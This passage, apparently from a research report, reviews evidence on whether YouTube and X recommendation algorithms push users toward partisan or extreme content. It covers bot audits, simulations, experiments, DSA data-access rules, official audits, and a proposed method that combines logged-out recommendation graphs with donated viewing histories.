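An earlier report on the project, Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, covers 527 people who followed a fixed rule for 20 steps. Liberals and conservatives did receive different suggestions, even though they couldn't choose what to click. The difference was very small, and the report grouped people by ideology rather than party, so the two results may not conflict. The report also suggests that the conservative drift could arise because YouTube favours conservative videos or because the videos available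 on the site lean that way to begin with, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In their later study with bots, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real viewing with what happens when somebody stops choosing. They took 125 viewing histories from a newer Nielsen panel, 93 of them from people whose political viewing was mainly far-right. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had no reason to treat them differently. One bot then continued to copy the real person for another 60 videos. The other three became "counterfactual" bots and followed a rule:

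- click the top suggestion beside the video
- click a random one of the first 30 suggestions beside the video
- click a random one of the first 15 suggestions on the homepage

The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

where $y_{\text{user}}$ is the score of the videos the real person went on to watch and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score of the videos a rule led to. A positive result means that the person's own path was more partisan than the path of someone who only followed recommendations.

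For centrist viewers, the paths hardly differed. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to less partisan videos on average than the real person watched. When the bots followed suggestions beside the video, this gap grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60. Thirty far-right videos would therefore add about 0.09 to the gap, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores (0.08). The paths did not tend to become more or less extreme with each step.

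The results were similar for far-left viewers and for bots that had subscribed to the three channels the person visited most. But the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may respond differently to slower viewing.

The experiment is strong evidence that passively following suggestions doesn't take partisan viewers further than they would go themselves, but it doesn't rule out that recommendations affect what they watch. Suppose that two of the 20 suggestions beside every video are far-right (an invented number). A bot that picks at random will watch about 10% far-right videos, while a person who always picks one of those two will watch only far-right videos. The comparison would then make YouTube look like a moderating influence, even though every far-right video the person watched came from its suggestions. The real person's history also doesn't show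 what they would have watched without recommendations, because YouTube was recommending videos to them all along.

### The amplification paradox

Some audits with bots, including the one by Haroon and colleagues, found that blindly following recommendations led to more partisan videos, but studies of browsing records found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme content. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people to consume it, and built a simulation in which both findings hold. (Ribeiro is the Horta Ribeiro who led the 2019 audit of political channels.)

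The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each user attaches a fixed value, or utility, to every item. Centre items appeal to many users, while far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few and hardly at all to the rest.

The recommender knows nothing about politics. For each user $i$, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and scores every item $j$ by

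$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \cos(s_i, s_k)\, s_{kj}}{\sum_k \cos(s_i, s_k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the ten similar users, $\cos(s_i, s_k)$ measures how similar user $k$'s history is to user $i$'s, and $s_{kj}$ is 1 if user $k$ has consumed item $j$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of similar users who consumed the item, weighted by their similarity to user $i$. The user gets 20 suggestions at a time.

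All users first build histories of about 60 items each by choosing suggestions in proportion to their utility. The researchers then replace one user's whole history at a time with a single item and observe that user's next 20 choices.

In one version, the user picks suggestions at random, as many auditors' bots do. Wherever the user starts, the far-left and far-right shares of the suggestions grow. After a far-right first item, the far-right share rises from about 13%, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17%. This is probably because a few enthusiasts have consumed many of the same 75 items. Once random clicks have put several of these items into a user's history, the enthusiasts become that user's most similar neighbours, and the recommender suggests more of what they consumed.

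In the other version, the user chooses according to utility. Consider an invented list of 20 suggestions, of which three are niche items and 17 are ordinary ones. A random picker chooses a niche item 15% of the time. For a typical user, an ordinary item has a utility of 1 and a niche item 0.1, so the chance of a niche choice is $0.3/17.3$, or about 2%. For an enthusiast with the utilities reversed, the chance from the same list is $3/4.7$, or about 64%. A typical user who keeps ignoring niche items also continues to resemble mainstream users, and so gets fewer niche suggestions in later lists.

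Ribeiro and colleagues define a recommender as amplifying a topic for a user if they consume more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. By this standard, users who followed their preferences consumed fewer extreme items, on average, than they would have without the recommender. The effect depends on how few people like a topic, not on its politics, so it could equally apply to other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry.

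Under this definition, a person with a strong taste for extremist videos could receive them all day without any "amplification". The definition makes sense if the concern is whether YouTube overrides what people want, but a finding of no amplification is much less reassuring to someone who worries about what those viewers may do to others.

Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that a simple recommender can produce both findings, but they tested only one set of parameters. Users' tastes also never change in the model, so it leaves out the possibility that a recommended video makes someone want more of the same, which is central to the fear of radicalisation.

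On YouTube, the evidence for one half of the paradox has weakened. The people who followed fixed rules for Brown and colleagues did not drift to the extremes on average, and neither did the bots in the 2024 experiment, which Ribeiro and West also worked on. The objection to random walkers doesn't depend on these results. A graph can show that extreme videos are reachable, but how often people reach them depends on their preferences as well as on the links.

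### Effects on attitudes

Someone who watches a recommended video may still not change their mind. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a YouTube-like website and stocked it with videos about gun control or the minimum wage. The suggestions came from YouTube's API and were not personalised, so the experiments in effect sent people through an edited recommendation graph.

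In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again right after.

The slanted suggestions changed what people chose, raising the share of videos from a participant's own side by an average of 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. They hardly changed opinions. Most comparisons showed no detectable effect, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

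The surveys could detect persuasion. Among moderates who received slanted suggestions, those whose first video was conservative ended up with slightly more conservative views than those whose first video was liberal. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by assigning people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. People whose videos became steadily more extreme did not change their views more than people whose videos stayed at the same level.

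The participants watched for only about 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. People may be easier to persuade on subjects they have thought about less than gun control.

Longer-term evidence is much harder to interpret. For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories for the months in between. They measured extremism by people's willingness to support organisations that break the law or use violence for a cause. Among the participants with enough viewing data for a comparison, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had changed little.

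The videos watched by the first group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13.0% more language about grievances. This could mean that angry videos make people more extreme, or that people who are becoming more extreme look for angry videos. Some of the 52 may not have changed much, because selecting people with the largest differences between two surveys also selects people whose answers fluctuated by chance. The study did not record which videos YouTube had recommended.

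### Small groups and rare paths

Most of these results are averages, but the viewing that worries people is concentrated in a small group. In Chen and colleagues' sample of 1,181 people, 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. We can learn very little about them from an average, and seven people are too few to support precise conclusions about heavy viewers in general. Heavy viewers of fringe channels may also be less willing than others to let researchers record their browsing.

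The first report on the fixed-rule study contains another such group. Brookings counted 14 of 527 people (about 3%) whose suggestions became both very narrow and more extreme than 95% of all suggestions in the study. The average participant moved only slightly, so a reader could not detect this group from the averages alone.

Chen, Brown, Liu and their colleagues all collected their data after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, as did Hosseinmardi and colleagues for the bot experiment. The older Nielsen panel covers the years before the change but doesn't include the recommendations people saw. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017, subscribed to it and was still watching it in 2020 would look, in the 2020 data, like a subscriber who seeks out extremist videos. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that their results can't show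 how YouTube worked before 2019. The browsing studies also leave out phones, and all of this evidence predates YouTube's switch to a language model for finding candidate videos.

Finally, a small percentage can still be a lot of people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on YouTube in an average month between 2016 and 2019. If 1.0% of YouTube's more than 250 million American users reached an extremist channel through the kind of step Chen and colleagues counted, that would be over 2.5 million people in less than half a year. This is a very rough extrapolation from about a dozen participants, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

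Chen and colleagues do not think their findings exonerate YouTube, according to Dartmouth, where Nyhan works. The company still hosts these channels, recommends their videos to subscribers and can share advertising revenue with their creators. It also decides which suggestions appear by default. If YouTube lists a Holocaust denier's channel beside a news report, it is fair to ask the company to remove the link even if hardly anyone clicks on it.

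## What further data can settle

A recommendation graph made without user histories does not show how much a history changes the lists, how many people receive them, what the ranking is optimized for, or what effects the recommendations have. Answering each of these questions requires different data.

| Open question | Data that could answer it | Main cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a history change the lists? | Trained sock puppets, or lists donated by real users | Accounts, machines and monitoring; recruiting people | Invented histories; unusual volunteers |
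| How many people receive a recommendation? | The platform's own counts, or a browsing panel | A long application; recruiting people | The platform decides what to count; too few heavy viewers |
| What does the ranking aim at? | The program together with its live settings and models | The platform's cooperation | The published version may not be the one that runs |
| What do the recommendations cause? | Experiments that change what people see | The platform's cooperation, or many volunteers | Short periods, mild content |

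Platforms can run the best experiments on the effects of recommendations. Twitter and Meta have both done so, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* notes that such experiments are rare and depend on the company's goodwill. Researchers can also experiment by altering volunteers' feeds in the browser.

### Sock puppets run by a language model

Most sock puppets follow a script, such as watching every cookery video to the end. In the AI-agent study, a language model, GPT-4o, made the choices instead. The researchers created 14 personas by sampling age, gender, race, education and city from American population figures, then gave each persona one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. They prompted the model to imagine being each person. For each post on X, the model read the text and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies,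 then chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

The design separates the effect of a user's behavior from the effect of what the platform knows about the user. All accounts of one persona had the same prompt. A quarter of them gave X the persona's own details, and the other three quarters each changed one detail: the birth date, the location of the IP address, or the gender suggested by the display name. If the feeds differed systematically, the changed detail was the likely cause.

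The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts but got only 826 through X's sign-up checks. They compared the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, with the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts made up about 5.4% of "For You" and 3.9% of "Following", a 39% increase. Right-leaning political posts were 23% more common in "For You", while left-leaning ones showed no significant change. The increase in toxic posts came from the left-leaning personas, for whom it was 80%.

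Changing a single detail had little effect on average, and none of the 18 average effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. On X, the same detail may therefore have opposite effects for different kinds of user. However, each group had only about 15 accounts, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

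Invented personas only partly solve the problem of unrepresentative histories. Their demographic details are realistic, but GPT-4o chose the actions that made up their histories. The agents opened the replies to 57% of posts and followed only 13 authors in about 243,000 decisions. Few real users seem likely to behave this way, and the difference could have affected the main result. If X treats opening the replies as a sign of interest, a left-leaning agent that keeps opening the replies to hostile posts will get more hostile posts. The model also judged each post with no memory of earlier ones, so its responses could not change in the way a real user's might after getting bored or changing their mind.

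Fourteen personas are also a small sample. Four belong to Pew's "Outsider Left", which makes up 10% of the American public. None belongs to the "Stressed Sideliners", who mostly ignore politics and make up 15% of adults.

The researchers reply that their comparisons don't need agents that closely imitate people, because any fixed bias in GPT-4o would affect all accounts of a persona alike and largely cancel out when those accounts are compared. This is a good answer if the question is whether X reacts to a birth date, but it doesn't help an auditor estimate the population average, which requires knowing which histories people really have and how many people have each. Agents that first replay donated histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots did, would give a closer estimate.

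### A question with no blank version

Auditors cannot use a blank observer to answer some questions, such as whether TikTok matches advertising to children's interests. An observer with no age or interests gives TikTok nothing to match advertising to.

The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only content that somebody pays the platform to promote. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova and colleagues tested both this kind of advertising and the kind that the definition leaves out, such as a video that a brand pays an influencer to make. They ran three pairs of accounts from German addresses in December 2025. Each pair had one account with a stated age of 16 or 17 and one with a stated age of 20 or 21, and the two shared an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair,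 on politics, because their labels for its videos were unreliable. Each account spent a day searching for its topic and liking and bookmarking matching videos, then scrolled through the feed for an hour a day.

A model sorted the commercial videos into paid advertisements, promotional videos that the creators had labelled as such, and promotional videos without a label. The measure of profiling was

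$$\text{profiling effect} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{others}}$$

where $p_{\text{own}}$ is the share of an account's advertising that matched its interest, and $p_{\text{others}}$ is the share on that same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 promotional videos (92%) were about beauty. For the other two minors it was 5 of 89 (6%), so the effect was 86 percentage points. The effects for the fitness and gaming minors were 84 and 93 points. Adults' paid advertisements showed effects of only 10 to 16 points.

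These differences are far too large to be noise, even with one account per age and interest, but their meaning is less certain. The accounts liked every beauty video they recognised, so TikTok filled their feeds with beauty videos, some of which promoted a product. This could happen without TikTok treating promotional videos differently from the rest. Solarova and colleagues object that ordinary recommendation can deliver advertising to children by interest in this way, and the law doesn't count it.

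The researchers' other conclusion, that TikTok does not profile minors for paid ads, is weaker. The three minors' accounts received only 28 paid ads in total, and the fitness account received none. Three of the gaming account's 7 ads matched its interest, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors' accounts. The researchers mark this difference as significant in their own table, although seven ads are too few for the test they used.

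The audit needed machines that could analyse videos as they played and people to supervise the accounts, so it covered only a few topics in one country. Demand for such checks is likely to grow. In 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and Boutopoulou asks who outside the company will be able to check whether such measures work.

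### Requests under Article 40

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act provides the right to request non-public data from platforms. Regulators had not approved any applications under this article when Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a keynote in September, as reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

The procedure explains part of the delay. A national regulator examines each application, often over several rounds, and the Irish regulator usually makes the final decision because most of the platforms have their European base in Ireland. Applicants have to apply separately for each platform, show that they can't get the data elsewhere, assess the privacy risks and meet strict security standards. According to Weller, the catalogues in which platforms are supposed to describe their data are still superficial.

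Platforms and researchers also disagree about what "data" means. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define the word, and that platforms prefer to read it as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance.

Aggregated data would be enough to answer some questions. An auditor could ask how many times YouTube showed video B beside video A in a given month, split by whether the viewer had a watch history. Those two counts would show how often the recommendation appeared and much of the difference between lists generated without a history and those real users see, without identifying anyone. They would not show how one person's list changes as their history grows, which requires a sequence of individual lists. Researchers have also asked for records of the platforms' own tests of new features, which would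 probably be the best available evidence on causes.

### What the official auditors could verify

The Act also requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues compared the public versions of the first reports on four platforms, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. One task was to check whether a user's choice among recommender options changes the recommendations.

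YouTube's auditor, EY, compared recommendations before and after changing the options. It concluded that the choices "influence the main parameters of the recommender system" but did not measure by how much. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems.

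TikTok's auditor reached a negative conclusion and YouTube's a positive one, although the two faced comparable difficulties. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit limits reach negative conclusions, while claims without supporting figures pass. So these reports are not evidence that YouTube's options work better than TikTok's.

The reports also do not establish whether the option without profiling, which Article 38 requires, ignores a user's history. Outsiders could test this fairly cheaply by switching the option on for two groups of accounts, using each group to watch different things, say cookery and football, and checking whether the recommendations differed by more than noise. A second test follows from the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which advise platforms not to keep collecting data to profile a user while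 that option is active. If profiling were switched back on for the cookery group and cookery suggestions appeared immediately, the platform had presumably kept a record of what those accounts watched.

Auditors can't rely on a platform's own explanations either. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

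Later reports may use better methods. The companies had not published all of their 2026 reports by 1 December of that year. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports don't address whether the companies keep users safe.

### What published code leaves out

A program's code can show what a ranking is designed to achieve if the settings are included. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through X's code from the finished timeline, tracing each value through the components that supplied it until they found its source or reached something X had not released.

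The published code fully shows some rules, such as one that drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring. But X withheld the live ranking weights and set all 30 to zero in the published code, so the code shows which reactions X can reward but not which ones it does. X could disclose more, since a document published alongside the 2023 release gave weights under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

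X's published code only partly shows how paid verification affects ranking. In 2023 the program multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 release those boosts no longer run. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but the model is not public, so nobody outside X can tell whether paying raises a score. X's language model, Grok, can also attach labels such as "spam" and "low quality" to posts, and filters can remove a post because of some of these labels, but the release doesn't define them.

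Published code can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current product never runs, so a reader who didn't check might have reported mechanisms that X had already abandoned. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code, and in January 2026 X published a rewritten version that the audit does not cover. The Act doesn't list source code among the data that researchers can request, but it doesn't exclude it either, so a request for the live weights might succeed.

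Even complete code would not contain the posts or user data, so an auditor would still have to look at people's feeds to find out how much extreme content they receive.

### The limits of donated data

Donated recommendation lists reflect real histories, so they are the most direct evidence of how far lists generated without a history differ from real ones. But heavy viewers of extremist channels may be reluctant to donate. Suppose, for illustration, that these heavy viewers are 1% of all viewers and that 40% of their suggestions are harmful, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The true average is then about 0.9%. If heavy viewers are half as likely as others to donate, the donated lists average about 0.7%, and recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would not change that. Weighting the sample by age and gender helps only if they predict who watches extremist channels.

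A browser extension also starts recording only on the day a person installs it, so it captures a few weeks or months of recommendations shaped by years of viewing. People can export their older watch history, but the export doesn't show what else the platform suggested. Most extensions work only in desktop browsers. Researchers can't assign histories to volunteers, so they can't test how the platform treats kinds of people who did not sign up.

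### Joining a graph to a small sample

A logged-out graph can cover thousands of videos with little effort, but it contains no user histories. An auditor can combine it with a sample of donated histories, which covers few videos, by using the sample only to estimate how much the recommendations shown to real users differ from those shown without a history.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the suggestions shown beside German election videos on desktop computers during one fortnight is harmful. The numbers in this example are invented. A program collects the lists of suggestions that appear beside 5,000 such videos when the recommender has no user history. It also records each video's view count at the start and end of the fortnight, so the auditor can weight each list by the views its video gained.

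Meanwhile, 400 volunteers install an extension that records the list beside every election video they open. Each time, the auditor's server immediately requests the list for the same video from a German address without cookies. Every donated list then has a blank twin for the same video, country and moment. The estimate is

$$\hat{E} = B + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - b_j)$$

where $B$ is the harmful share in the blank lists for all 5,000 videos, weighted by views, $x_j$ is the average harmful share in volunteer $j$'s lists, and $b_j$ is the average in their blank twins. For simplicity, assume that everybody watches equally many videos.

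| Lists | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Blank, all 5,000 videos | 2.0% |
| Blank, videos the volunteers opened | 2.6% |
| Donated, videos the volunteers opened | 3.1% |

The gap is 3.1 − 2.6 = 0.5 points, so the estimate is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5%. The graph alone would have given 2.0%, because it leaves out histories. The donated lists alone would have given 3.1%, because the volunteers opened more videos with harmful neighbours than the public did.

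The combination can also be more precise than the donated lists alone. Suppose the harmful share has a standard deviation of 6 points across volunteers, but the gap has a standard deviation of only 3, because a video with many harmful suggestions tends to have them for everyone. With 400 volunteers, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96 \times 3/\sqrt{400} \approx 0.3$ points for the gap and 0.6 for the donated lists alone. Without the blank twins, the auditor would need 1,600 volunteers for the same precision. Random variation between requests widens the margin but doesn't bias the gap, since it raises the harmful share in some lists and lowers it in others.

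This gain is not guaranteed. If $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $x_j$ and $b_j$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the gap varies less than the donated shares only when

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_b}{2\sigma_x}$$

On a surface such as a homepage, where a user's history replaces nearly all the recommendations, the correlation could be so low that subtracting the blank lists would only add noise.

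The greater danger is that the volunteers have the wrong mix of histories. Suppose 20 of the 400 regularly watch fringe channels and have an average gap of +11.9 points, while the other 380 have a gap of −0.1. Together they produce the 0.5 points. But the estimate then depends on how common such viewers really are:

| Fringe viewers' share of the audience | Average gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 points | 2.1% |
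| 5% (as in the sample) | 0.5 points | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.1% |

This range is wider than the statistical margin of 2.2% to 2.8%, and more volunteers of the same kind would not narrow it. The auditor would do better to recruit extra fringe viewers, because the estimate depends heavily on a figure drawn from only 20 of them. Their true share should come from another source. A browsing panel could give a rough value, and YouTube could provide a much better one under Article 40, as a single percentage that identifies nobody.
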